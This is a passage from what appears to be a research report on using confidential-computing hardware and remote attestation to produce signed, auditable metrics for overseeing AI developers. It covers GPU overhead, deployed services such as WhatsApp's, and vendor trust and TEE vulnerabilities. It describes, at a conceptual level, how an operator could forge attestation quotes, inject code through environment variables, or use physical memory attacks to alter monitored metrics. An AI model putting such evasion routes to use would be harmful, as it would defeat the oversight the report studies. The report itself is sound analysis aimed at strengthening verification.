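If a model has 60 layers and its GPUs exchange results twice per layer, an added delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange would make each token take 1.2 to 1.8 milliseconds longer. Verma and Drean found a large slowdown of this kind. When a single user queried Kimi K2.6 on eight GPUs, the time per token rose by 118%. However, Asad and Grunseid found no slowdown when MiniMax served one request on eight GPUs at about 5.8 milliseconds per token. Their software used its own routine for combining the GPUs' results, which may avoid most of the delay.

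On Blackwell, confidential mode also disables multicast, a feature that lets the NVLink switch add up results from several GPUs. Verma and Drean explain that Blackwell treats the switch as untrusted, so the switch can't work on unencrypted data. Hopper's multi-GPU mode trusts the switch and keeps multicast. Part of Blackwell's extra overhead therefore comes from stronger protection against an operator who tampers with the connections between GPUs, which matters when the operator is the party being monitored.

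A confidential virtual machine on a Blackwell B300 server can have one, two, four or eight GPUs, whereas Hopper allows only one or all eight. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two GPUs in one of these B300 virtual machines. They warn that the attestation evidence does not cover the switch's routing tables or the host program that sets them, so an auditor has to trust the operator about both.

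### Nvidia's figures and other measurements

Nvidia's July 2026 blog post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of ordinary performance. Nvidia ran a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on a B300 server, using SGLang with the confidential-mode patches. Only two of the 14 combinations of load and prompt length reached 98%. Throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, and by 3.9% on average. The post gives enough detail for others to repeat the test, but Nvidia was testing its own product. The baseline also ran without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up traffic between GPUs, so an operator who normally uses that option might lose more.

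The two other Blackwell studies mostly cover unmodified software. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, so they also have a commercial interest.

| Measured by | Job on B300 GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Qwen3.5 397B, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B on one GPU, vLLM | 11–22% |
| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6 on eight GPUs, vLLM | 30–48% |
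| Verma and Drean | Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on eight GPUs | 21–30% |
| Yin and Wang | Two dense models on one GPU, vLLM | 13–14% |
| Yin and Wang | Two mixture-of-experts models on one GPU, vLLM | 25–28% |
| Yin and Wang | GPT-OSS-120B at 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |

These results support Asad and Grunseid's main finding that software accounts for much of the overhead on a single GPU. Verma and Drean found that the time per token increased by only about 1% with TensorRT-LLM, a serving program that Nvidia has adapted to confidential mode. The results also confirm that overhead grows when a model is divided among more GPUs. With one request, Kimi kept 59% of its speed on four GPUs and 46% on eight.

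The 1.1% in the last row is weak evidence about capacity. Requests arrived slowly enough for the server to keep up in either mode, so tokens per second depended mostly on how many tokens users requested.

In Yin and Wang's tests of their repairs, Qwen3.6-27B with overlap turned off produced 4,104 tokens per second in confidential mode and 4,153 in ordinary mode, a difference of about 1%. But turning overlap off also slows the ordinary server, which produced 4,522 tokens per second with overlap on. An operator who moves from the best ordinary setting to the best of these confidential settings therefore loses 9% of throughput, compared with 21% if overlap stays on.

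Their other repair moves the blocking copy to a separate thread, much like Nvidia's patch. According to the abstract, it recovers up to 92% of the loss. In the test with 512 requests, throughput rose from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 in ordinary mode. The repaired version therefore ran at 92% of the ordinary speed, but the repair recovered only about half of the loss. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a summary of the study for a wider audience, opens with a matrix multiplication that kept 99.8% of its speed. That test hardly involves the CPU, so it is a poor guide to the speed of a real service.

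For training, the forecast was much too low. Fields expected an overhead of 2.5% for LoRA fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but Verma and Drean measured a loss of 29.7% on a newer model of the same size. Full fine-tuning lost 21.0%. Asad and Grunseid's 16-bit runs lost only 10% to 12% when expressed as throughput, perhaps because the GPUs did more computation between exchanges. None of these runs used more than eight GPUs or more than one server, so Fields's forecast of 1% for pre-training a 405-billion-parameter model remains untested. GPUDirect RDMA is blocked on Blackwell, as on Hopper, so the overhead of a large cluster could be well above any figure in the table.

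### Monitoring without hardware profilers

As on Hopper, confidential mode switches off the GPU's profiling tools. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's profiler no longer recorded activity on the GPU. The usual timers for GPU events were also unreliable and could return negative durations. They could time single commands only in a debug mode that slowed the GPU, so they excluded those runs from their throughput figures.

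A monitoring program in confidential mode therefore has to compute its metrics in software. Ordinary code can calculate gradient norms, output entropy and weight hashes from the model's own data, but the restriction is a serious limitation for an auditor who wants an independent measurement of how much work the chip did. The program can estimate this from the model's size and the number of tokens processed, but only for work that passed through the program.

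Some coarse readings remain available, including a global clock on the GPU, power draw and utilisation, but they need careful interpretation. A GPU in a bad state after earlier jobs reported 100% utilisation while doing less work than usual. Power draw also changes in confidential mode. With 64 requests to Qwen3-8B on unmodified software, the GPU drew 543 watts instead of 687 because it spent more time idle. Throughput fell by a larger proportion than power draw, so the energy per token rose by 29%. An auditor who compares a data centre's electricity use with its declared work, as Gloria Z proposes, would need separate reference values for confidential mode and for each version of the serving software.

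### The combined overhead of a signed metric

None of the Blackwell studies signed any metrics, but their results can be combined with the signing times from the prototypes:

overhead = c + m/(k·t) + s/(b·t)

Here t is the ordinary time for one step, and c is the share that confidential mode adds to it. Computing the metric takes time m and happens every k steps, and signing takes time s and happens every b steps. The terms can be added because each is a share of the same ordinary step. The Nemotron test on one B200 supplies the first two values in this example:

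- t = 21.81 ms, which Asad and Grunseid measured with 64 requests at once.
- c = 1.7%, from the same test.
- m = 0.1 ms, an assumed value for computing the entropy of the outputs and copying it to the processor.
- k = 1, also assumed, so the program computes the entropy at every step.
- s = 0.6 ms or 4.8 ms, both measured on other machines. The lower value is the top of Duddu and He's range for a signature with an attested key on a TDX machine, and the higher one is Laminator's slowest such signature.

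| Signing time | Sign every step | Every 10 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 ms | 4.9% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 4.8 ms | 24.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |

With the slower signature and b = 1, for example, the sum is 1.7% + 0.5% + 22.0% = 24.2%. Signing every hundredth step lowers the sum to 2.4% and leaves at most 2.2 seconds of readings unsigned. The calculation assumes that the server stops while it signs. Signing on a spare processor core could avoid most of that delay, even with a signature for every step.

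Fields cites a longer time, 0.38 seconds, for AIBoMGen, a system that produces signed records of training jobs. That figure covers a complete record and comes from a system without a TEE, so it is a poor estimate of s.

The assumed value of m is the weakest part of the example. On a server that overlaps its steps, copying the entropy to the processor could block the program, just as copying the tokens does. On unmodified software, confidential mode added 2.8 milliseconds to each Qwen3-8B step. If reading the metric stalled the program for that long, m/(k·t) would rise from 0.5% to 12.8%. The program should copy the readings on a separate thread to prevent this.

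If the service pauses while the weights are copied and hashed, an operator who accepts 1% of extra overhead can hash Nemotron's weights only about once every 3.2 hours. The model's 120 billion parameters take up about 60 gigabytes at four bits each. Copying them out takes 6 seconds at the 10 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured, and hashing them takes another 109 seconds at PAL\*M's speed.

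Signing adds very little overhead to training. The 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers has t = 13.95 seconds and c = 13.3%. Signing its gradient norm at every step adds 0.03%, even with the slower signature.

The formula leaves out start-up, and Asad and Grunseid did not time start-up or attestation. Nvidia says attestation is typically a one-time event that adds no delay to individual requests. That fits a log whose signing key needs only one attestation quote, but an auditor who wants a new quote every minute would have to add the overhead of producing each one.

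Loading the model can take much longer than the quote. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B into a confidential B300 with vLLM's standard loader, and 8.4 seconds with a loader they designed for confidential mode. They report no time for an ordinary machine, so the share due to confidential mode is unknown. A 287-second load is 0.3% of a day of service, but 8% of an auditor's one-hour test.

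### Vera Rubin

Nvidia's next chip generation, Vera Rubin, began shipping in August 2026. On its product page *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia promises performance comparable to that of unencrypted models. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts every bus (a link that carries data between chips). Neither statement is a measurement, and nobody appears to have published a benchmark of Rubin in confidential mode by early October 2026.

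Results on Blackwell suggest that faster chips could have a higher percentage overhead if the path between processor and GPU stays the same. Yin and Wang ran one vLLM workload on two Blackwell cards. It lost about 10% of its performance on the slower RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the B300, where the fixed delays took up more of each step because the rest of the step was shorter. In the example with 185 commands, the delay of 2.27 milliseconds added 50% to a step of 4.51 milliseconds. On a GPU twice as fast, the same delay would add 100%.

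Inline encryption would remove the bounce buffers and should make copying much faster. Verma and Drean expect it to reduce the overhead once processors, drivers and operating systems support it, as do Asad and Grunseid. It might barely reduce the delay of 10 to 15 microseconds added to each exchange between GPUs, because that delay also occurred on Hopper's unencrypted links. A rack that splits one model across 72 GPUs could have many such exchanges in every step.

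## What deployed services show about attestation in practice

Apple, Meta and Google already run AI services in which a user's device attests the server before sending it any data. These services use attestation to protect privacy, not to monitor models, but the device does much the same job as an auditor. Unlike the prototypes, these services must handle real attackers, frequent software updates and users who may not trust the operator.

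### How a device checks the server

Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle requests that are too demanding for the user's device. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, explains that Apple publishes every production build to a public append-only log, and devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log. Apple could still deploy software that leaks data, but doing so would leave evidence that researchers could find.

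Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It combines TEEs on AMD processors with Google's AI chips (TPUs), and the device again verifies the server's attestation before opening an encrypted session.

WhatsApp's Private Processing summarises unread messages and suggests wording for replies. It relies on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and on Nvidia's H100. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper whose third version is dated October 2026, describes the exchange in detail:

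1. The phone presents an anonymous credential, which shows that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app but not whose app it is. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. This makes it hard for Meta to steer a particular user towards a compromised machine.
2. The confidential virtual machine generates a key pair and obtains a quote from the AMD chip. The quote covers the machine's measurements, the public key and a nonce from the phone.
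3. The server puts the quote in the certificate for the encrypted connection. It adds proof that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has logged the hashes of the software and the model.
4. The phone follows the certificates to AMD's root key, which is built into the app. It also checks the nonce, the firmware version and Cloudflare's signatures, and confirms that nothing has expired or been revoked.
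5. If every check passes, the phone sends the messages.

The virtual machine, not the phone, checks the GPU at start-up. It compares the GPU's report with Nvidia's reference values and shuts down if they differ. The phone can rely on the result because the measurement covers the code that performs the check.

Cloudflare timestamps and numbers each log entry. Meta promises researchers access to the programs behind the entries but keeps the models and system prompts private. Anyone can therefore confirm that a phone accepted a model with a logged hash, but researchers can't test how that model behaves. The simplest monitored invariant, an unchanged weight hash, has the same limitation.

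Attestation also doesn't guarantee that all data stay inside the TEE. A valid quote shows that the approved program is running, but that program may send data out. If a question requires current information, the WhatsApp model can write a web search query, which the service sends to Meta in plain text. The software allows up to five queries of 100 characters per prompt, and users can switch the feature off.

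### What the measurement left out

The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before its launch. The firm's report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Two of the eight concerned settings that could change the system's behaviour without changing its measurement (Trail of Bits, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

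The first was a set of environment variables, which programs read when they start. The virtual machine loaded them from files after the hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious Meta employee could have used the LD_PRELOAD variable to make Linux load an extra library, which could have copied every message to another server while the attestation quote remained valid.

Meta now allows only letters, digits and a few symbols in these variables and checks for dangerous ones such as LD_PRELOAD. This makes it harder to inject code, but such a filter would not stop an operator from raising a monitoring program's gradient limit, since the new value would still contain only digits. The way Meta handles the thresholds for its integrity checks would suit monitoring better. They have their own category in Cloudflare's log, so each new threshold requires a new public entry.

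The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which the hypervisor supplies to tell the operating system what hardware the machine has. A malicious hypervisor could have added a fake device with access to protected memory to these tables, then used it to read messages or encryption keys. Meta responded with a bootloader that verifies the tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement.

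The other six high-severity findings concerned the checks around the measurement. The last column combines the fixes that Trail of Bits reports with the design in Meta's current white paper.

| Gap | Possible consequence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No nonce in the quote | An attacker who broke into one TEE could reuse its quote and keys indefinitely | The quote includes the phone's nonce |
| The phone believed the firmware's own version number | Old, vulnerable firmware could claim to be up to date | The phone checks the version in AMD's certificate |
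| The phone accepted any genuine AMD chip | An attacker could use a chip in a private laboratory | A log lists the authorised machines |
| No check of the GPU's report | An altered or unprotected GPU could join the system | The virtual machine checks the report at start-up |
| No enforcement of log categories | Software logged for one purpose could pass for another | The phone rejects entries from the wrong category |
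| Outsiders could not rebuild the software image | Researchers could not link the source code to the hash | Meta has made progress, but full reproducibility remains difficult |

Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely before launch and four partially. The remaining eight were all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits regards the problems as implementation mistakes rather than flaws in TEEs themselves, and expects other deployments to make the same mistakes.

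Finding the mistakes took a 12-week audit by Trail of Bits and a separate 115-person-day review by NCC Group (2025). Meta's bug bounty rules, *WhatsApp Private Processing*, offer up to $300,000 for ways to run code inside the TEE, including by bypassing attestation. A monitoring system would need similar scrutiny, and more than one audit if its software kept changing. Meta, for example, releases a new base image for its virtual machines every week.

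Some of the fixes would also be less effective against a developer that owns the hardware. WhatsApp's list of authorised machines keeps out a chip that an outsider has tampered with, but a monitored developer's own machines would be on the list. Meta also accepts that H100s exchange data over unencrypted NVLink. This is partly because nobody sells equipment to tap such a fast connection, but a developer with years of access to its own servers might build some.

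### Diverted connections

In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attested connection can be diverted to another machine without the user noticing, as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports. The affected systems include WhatsApp's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* describes the flaw in a third system, Cocos AI. Antipov (2026), in *Защищенные чаты WhatsApp и скрытая подмена серверов*, writes that his source mentions no attacks on real systems.

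The researchers recommend attesting the server after the encrypted connection is set up rather than during set-up. Cocos AI has moved in this direction, and its maker, Absmach, presents version 0.9.0 as a mitigation in the post *Beyond the Identity Crisis*. Meta's October 2026 white paper still describes an attestation quote inside the connection's certificate, which the phone receives during set-up. The Internet Engineering Task Force's working group on attested connections is adding formal verification to its standards process, according to SC Media.

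The finding matters more for private messages than for signed metrics, because a user who connects to the wrong machine may reveal a secret immediately. An auditor checks the signature on each record, so which machine delivered it doesn't matter, provided the signing key has stayed inside the TEE.

### A design from an AI developer

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles for protecting both customers' data and a developer's model weights. It does not describe a service that Anthropic runs. In the design, the weights stay encrypted until a TEE proves that it is running approved software. A key-management service can enforce this by releasing the decryption key only after it has checked the attestation.

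In the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the model's owner must be able to confirm which program receives the weights, but a similar check for the customer on the program that receives the data is optional. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that without this check, the customer has to trust the model's owner as well as the cloud company. An auditor would need this check.

The design covers inference but not training or the security of the connections between AI chips. One of its suggestions is that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights confidential from the start of training, so that even its own staff can't access them directly. This would be useful for monitoring, because the developer could not quietly run a second, unmonitored copy of the model if the weights existed only inside approved TEEs. It could still train a different model elsewhere, so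 this would close only part of the gap that Gloria Z describes.

### What customers can use

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out machines with confidential computing, on which customers can build attested AI services. Some companies run the model themselves. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (September 2026) gives Alibaba Cloud's Confidential MaaS as an example of confidential inference, and smaller companies such as Phala and Tinfoil also run models on confidential GPUs. Customers can verify such a service only if the company gives them the quote and enough information about the software to interpret the quote's measurements.

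*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 10 September 2026) assesses how ready the technology is for regulators. It rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and finds that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis. The count is a poor guide to what a customer can buy, because a mechanism needs only some underlying technology in production at one major provider to receive the top rating, and that technology may not yet amount to a usable check.

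Ansari's favourable ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low to medium capabilities. Ansari rates none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a state-level operator. These limits matter more for monitoring an operator than the count of fifteen.

Existing services show that attestation can protect privacy in consumer products, while Unmitigated Risk argues that the general infrastructure for attestation doesn't work at scale. The two claims may be compatible. Apple and Meta control the software on the server and the software that checks it, so they can update the two together. An outside auditor would have to track approved hashes for software and firmware from several companies, none of which it controls.

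Apple also controls the chips, which would be a drawback if Apple were being monitored, because the auditor would have to accept attestation quotes that depend on Apple's own root key. Meta relies on AMD and Nvidia instead, and its threat model excludes collusion with either.

### Metrics that leave the TEE

Programs in WhatsApp's system keep numerical counters, which a task manager outside the TEE collects for Meta's monitoring systems. Meta also collects processor and memory use, along with each GPU's utilisation, temperature and power draw. These figures help engineers find faults. Meta does not describe signing or publishing them, so they do not count as signed metrics.

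WhatsApp's optional transparency reports come closer to a signed record. A user who turns them on can export a list of requests, with the attestation quote and Cloudflare's signatures for the machines that handled them. The list identifies the software that produced each answer but contains no metric of the model's behaviour, and each user sees only their own requests. Duddu and He's prototype can sign a verdict on every answer, but it is a research system.

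Meta could turn its counters into signed metrics with modest changes. The measured software would have to sign each value before the task manager collects it, and an outside log would have to store the results. The prototypes suggest that this would add little overhead if the software signed with an attested key.

Privacy is the greater obstacle. Meta limits which system metrics leave the TEE, and at what time resolution, because detailed readings could reveal something about users' messages. The entropy of a single answer might do the same. An auditor could instead ask for averages over thousands of requests, which would reveal less about any one user but could hide a backdoor that affects only a few answers.

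## What the chip vendor is trusted with, and how that trust has failed

Anyone who checks a signed metric follows a chain of certificates that ends at a chip vendor's root key. Beyond that, the verifier has to trust the vendor to make and guard its keys properly, design the chip well, and respond properly when somebody finds a flaw. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke guarantees of Intel's and AMD's TEEs. Some of the findings would let an operator forge quotes, which would make any metrics signed under those quotes worthless as evidence.

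### What the verifier takes on trust

Each chip has its own secret key, which the vendor must generate, fuse into the chip and keep from everyone else. Gloria Z finds the origin of these keys the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept. Anyone who has such a key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid quotes for any measurement without owning the chip. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, points out that every Intel SGX platform has a unique attestation key, so one leak compromises only that processor's identity. But someone who copied the key that Intel uses to sign certificates could certify keys for any number of processors that don't exist.

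The vendor is also trusted to certify only real chips. Intel's *Services to Meet Today's Heightened Security Demands* describes how the company registers platforms and supplies the data that third parties need to check SGX and TDX quotes. According to Intel's TDX setup guide, a signature that leads back to an Intel certificate authority guarantees that a genuine Intel processor produced the quote. This holds only if Intel certifies nothing else. If a corrupt employee or a government with enough leverage obtained a certificate for a key on an ordinary computer, the verifier could not distinguish that computer's quotes from those of a real chip. Gloria Z thinks such collusion "may not be so far-fetched" when national security or trillions of dollars are at stake, and doubts that a treaty could rely only on vendors from one country. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all based in the United States.

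Anyone relying on a confidential virtual machine built with Intel's TDX has to trust several components from Intel: the processor hardware, the TDX module (firmware that manages the virtual machines), the authenticated code modules and the enclave that signs quotes. Intel's white paper on TDX lists what does not have to be trusted, including the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the machine's administrator. The hardware records the measurement and version of the TDX module, so a verifier knows which module is running but not whether it works properly. If the isolation fails, an operator could change a metric before the program signs it, and every measurement would still match.

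Outside reviews reduce this uncertainty. Google reviewed Intel's TDX and found five vulnerabilities, all of which Intel patched, and 35 other weaknesses or possible improvements (Windows Report, *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration*). But few auditors could do the same work, and nobody outside the industry can follow a chip through its manufacture.

Verifiers also rely on vendors to disclose flaws. If a vendor doesn't disclose one, an auditor will keep accepting quotes from machines the vendor knows are vulnerable. Vendors also decide what attestation reveals about a known problem. In April 2026, Intel (2026) announced that its certification service would start to refer to an updated security advisory for a potentially affected platform. Intel also asked customers to make sure that the server's manufacturer had completed certain security settings, so in practice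 the verifier trusts the manufacturer too.

Finally, the vendor has to revoke compromised keys. Intel's service publishes revocation lists, which a local server can cache, according to documentation from enclaive, a confidential computing company. A quote forged with a stolen key will pass if Intel hasn't listed the key or if the verifier's copy of the list is out of date. A vendor could also harm honest users by revoking genuine chips or closing a service that verifiers need. Intel shut down an older SGX attestation service on 2 April 2025, after telling users which alternatives to move to. A vendor acting under government pressure might give less notice.

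### One quote through two companies' services

A machine with TDX and an Nvidia GPU produces evidence that depends on both companies. Fields describes a combined check, which, with the signing step from Intel's guide added, runs as follows:

1. Intel's TD Quoting Enclave signs the virtual machine's measurements, which produces the TDX quote. The program in the virtual machine also requests an attestation report from the GPU.
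2. The program sends both to Intel Trust Authority, an online verification service.
3. Intel's service checks the TDX quote and forwards the GPU report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. Nvidia's service compares the report with its reference values.
5. Intel's service combines the two results in a single token, which describes the state of the processor and the GPU.
6. A policy, written as a set of rules, determines whether that state is acceptable.

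Intel both certified the key behind the quote and judges whether the quote is valid. A compromised Intel service could approve a machine that has no working TEE, and could also misreport Nvidia's result. A compromised Nvidia service could approve altered GPU firmware, and Intel's token would pass that approval on. An auditor should therefore keep the original quote and GPU report, because no one can repeat the checks from the token alone.

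The path also stops working if either service is down. If each were available 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, both would be available 99.8% of the time, or about 17.5 hours of downtime a year instead of 8.8 for a single service. Fields also cites a warning from Intel that long delays at Nvidia's service can cause a nonce to expire, which forces the machine to start again.

An outage at either company need not prevent new confidential workloads from starting, although Fields claims it would do so worldwide. Under Intel's setup guide, any party can verify a TDX quote, and Intel offers open-source software for running an attestation service on one's own premises. The virtual machines behind WhatsApp's Private Processing check their GPU reports themselves. An auditor who verified both the TDX quotes and the GPU reports independently would need the two companies only for certificates,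 reference values and revocation lists, and could keep copies of these. Training that had already started would continue in any case, because the signing key needs only one quote. The risk is a hardware failure during an outage, because a restarted machine needs a new quote before its metrics count again.

Independent checks still rely on Intel's software. In August 2026, Intel patched a medium-severity flaw in its quote-verification library (Intel, 2026). The flaw could leave customers with too little detail for their own security checks.

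### The SGX component inside TDX

Buyers might think of TDX as a replacement for SGX, but TDX still needs SGX to sign its quotes. The TD Quoting Enclave is itself an SGX enclave, so Intel's guide requires SGX to be enabled on the machine. When the quoting enclave starts, it generates a key pair and passes the public key to a second enclave, which enclaive describes as a local certification authority. A signed metric therefore depends on this chain:

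Intel's root key → platform certificate → quoting enclave's key → TDX quote → program's key → signed metric

If SGX fails to protect the quoting enclave's key, anyone who obtains the key can forge TDX quotes, even if TDX itself has no flaw.

Fields notes that the failure would spread to the GPU. The GPU has its own key, which Nvidia certifies, but its report only shows that a genuine GPU started in confidential mode. The auditor knows that the monitored program uses this GPU because the program, inside its virtual machine, requested the report and set up the encrypted link. If the virtual machine is fake, the GPU's report is no evidence of where the model ran.

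Hansen (2022), a Linux kernel maintainer, asked on the kernel's mailing list whether the proposed TDX interface would still work if Intel removed SGX from its server processors, as it had already done with its processors for personal computers. In October 2026, Intel announced that Diamond Rapids, an upcoming generation of its Xeon processors, will be the last with SGX. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s and plans to improve attestation for TDX, but has not said when.

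Later processors will presumably need something else to sign TDX quotes, and auditors will have to trust that too. Disputes over a logged loan decision or training run could also come up years later, when Intel may no longer run the services for SGX platforms. An auditor should therefore store the certificates and revocation lists with the log rather than expect to download them later.

### The security record of 2025 and 2026

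Flaws that an operator can exploit through software are more worrying for cloud customers, and vendors usually patch them. AMD has patched three flaws in SEV-SNP that could be exploited without physical access. The first, CVE-2024-56161, was a high-severity flaw that let a machine's administrator defeat all of SEV-SNP's guarantees, according to Fields, and AMD issued fixes in 2025. A later flaw, CVE-2025-54510, exposed the memory of confidential virtual machines and allowed forged attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The third broke the integrity of these machines, and AMD released updates for it in July and October 2025 (The Hacker News, *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs*, 2026). In May 2026, AMD released fixes for further flaws in SEV-SNP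 and in the security processor that supports it, at least one of which required only administrator access (AMD, 2026).

Intel's record for 2026 is similar. In February, it released updates for high-severity flaws in the TDX module, including one that privileged software could use to gain further privileges (Intel, 2026). In August, it patched the same module again for high-severity flaws, at least one of them exploitable by software (Intel, 2026). On the same day, it fixed a high-severity flaw in Xeon 6 processors with TDX that low-level system software could exploit (Intel, 2026) and a medium-severity one that could leak information (Intel, 2026).

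Not every finding led to a patch. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to an academic claim that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from a TDX virtual machine without physical access, and it leaves the defence to the software inside the TEE. Such a leak wouldn't let an operator change a metric directly, but it would be serious if the signing program handled its private key carelessly. An auditor should therefore check that the program follows Intel's side-channel guidelines.

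Vendors respond differently when an attacker needs physical access. In 2025, Intel acknowledged two findings that put SGX's attestation keys at risk, but said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. A third finding that year, TEE.fail, defeated current TEEs from Intel and AMD and, SecurityWeek reports, Nvidia's GPU attestation. Intel and AMD both declared it out of scope. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), AMD also declared a flaw in its security processor out of scope, but patched it as an extra precaution. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* covers the most recent finding, a hardware attack from September 2026 that needs brief physical access, undermines memory protection in SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, and also falls outside both vendors' threat models.

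The DDRop attack could forge attestation on TDX but had a more limited effect on SEV-SNP. SC Media notes that no simple software patch is possible. On 22 October 2025, Keysight wrote that the two earlier findings did not directly apply to TDX or to systems with the newer DDR5 memory. Six days later, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledged that researchers had extended one of them to DDR5 systems.

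Gloria Z cautions against making too much of the number of vulnerabilities, since all complex systems have bugs and researchers need a long time to examine closed designs. That is fair, and a vendor that published no bulletins would deserve less trust. The kind of failure matters more than the count. An auditor can tolerate some leaks of information, but forged quotes remove the basis for trusting any of the log, and in these two years both a software flaw and physical attacks made forgery possible.

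Vendors' severity scores can also mislead an auditor. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives CVE-2025-54510 a score of 5.9 out of 10, and AMD gave StackWarp 4.6. The scores are moderate partly because the attacker needs administrator privileges, which the scoring system treats as an obstacle, but a monitored developer already has those privileges on its own servers.

A verifier may not learn of a flaw until months after AMD has released a fix. The researchers reported CVE-2025-54510 to AMD in August 2025. AMD released fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December and published the bulletin on 14 April 2026. The August 2026 bulletin came eight to nine months after the corresponding server fixes. Holding back the details until customers have patched is normal practice and protects them, but an auditor who waits for a bulletin before requiring an update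 may accept weak quotes for months. Requiring the newest firmware at all times would be safer, though comparing version numbers may not be enough to check for it. For one series of processors, the fix in the August 2026 bulletin left the bootloader's version number unchanged, and AMD lists a separate bit that marks patched machines.

### Why physical access is out of scope

Intel and AMD can reasonably say that they never promised to stop someone with access to the hardware. Intel cites a 2021 publication on the limits of its memory encryption, which it says offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against changed or replayed data. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) cites a table in the company's technical paper on SEV-SNP that excludes physical attacks, and says AMD plans no mitigations.

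Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) rejects this defence, because physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". That doesn't match what Intel and AMD documented. Gloria Z also describes the original aim as keeping out people with privileged software access, such as system administrators. But many buyers probably think they are getting protection against physical access, and an inspector would certainly need it.

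A cloud customer can tolerate this exclusion, and Nvidia's too, because the cloud company has little reason to tamper with its own machines. The remaining danger is a rogue employee, whom cameras and locked cages can deter. The advice that The Hacker News (2025) reports in place of a patch suits this situation. It is to run servers in secure physical environments and to choose cloud providers with independent physical protection.

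This advice is much less useful to an inspector monitoring a developer in the developer's own data centre, because the developer employs the guards and has the keys to the cages. Exploiting the September 2026 finding requires software control of the server and a short time alone with it, and the developer's technicians have both on any working day.

Intel adds that relying parties should understand how well a platform is physically protected, and that owners can show which platforms they control by identifying their platform certificates. A cloud customer can use this to confirm that a server belongs to a company with a reputation to lose, but for an inspector, the developer's ownership of the server is the problem. The certificates are more useful if inspectors have already examined and sealed particular servers, because they can then match each quote to a machine on their own list.

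### What patches, revocation and guards can do

Signed metrics are still useful despite these problems, because evidence can be valuable even if someone could forge it at great expense. Patches, revocation and guarded sites each make forgery harder, though they work best against different attackers.

Patches are effective against software flaws because attestation shows who has installed them. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* calls this process "Trusted Computing Base Recovery". Intel releases new signed components, and everyone involved has to deploy them before verifiers can rely on attestation to check for the update. Gloria Z would treat machines on older versions as insecure as soon as a patch is available. That may be reasonable for a web service, but for a training run on thousands of servers, an update that requires a reboot means an interruption, a new quote and a break in the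 log. Intel's TDX module alone needed security updates in both February and August 2026. An auditor might allow a grace period, but would have to treat metrics from that period as weaker evidence.

Revocation works only after somebody notices that a key has leaked. A cloud company that discovers a theft has good reason to report it, unlike a developer that extracted a key from its own processor. Keysight notes that a verifier can't tell from a quote whether the signing key was compromised. Even after a key is revoked, an auditor can't tell which of its past signatures were honest without establishing when the theft happened.

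Keysight warns that one stolen key could be used everywhere. An auditor can limit this by keeping a register of processors and refusing to accept the same identity for two machines at once. A developer would then need a separate key for each server it wanted to fake. This would make it hard to fake a whole data centre, which would involve many machines and probably many employees, any of whom might talk. A modest project would be easier to hide, since the 100 GPUs in Gloria Z's example of undeclared work would fit into 13 eight-GPU servers.

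The equipment is cheap. SC Media puts the hardware for the September 2026 finding at under $200, and The Hacker News puts the set-up for one of the 2025 findings at about $1,000. Almost all of the deterrent to cheating therefore has to come from the risk of being caught, which inspectors could raise with seals, cameras and unannounced visits. A yearly inspection would not be enough, because the attacker needs only brief access. The protection has to be continuous and outside the developer's control. Once inspectors have that much presence in a data centre, the TEE is only one part of the evidence, and arguably not the most important part.

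These measures could be adequate for a company that risks lawsuits and whistleblowers. They are less convincing for a government that can order its staff to keep silent and may have influence over a vendor. Fields acknowledges that TEEs do not provide cryptographic assurance against state-level adversaries with physical access.

### Whether the metrics survive a forged quote

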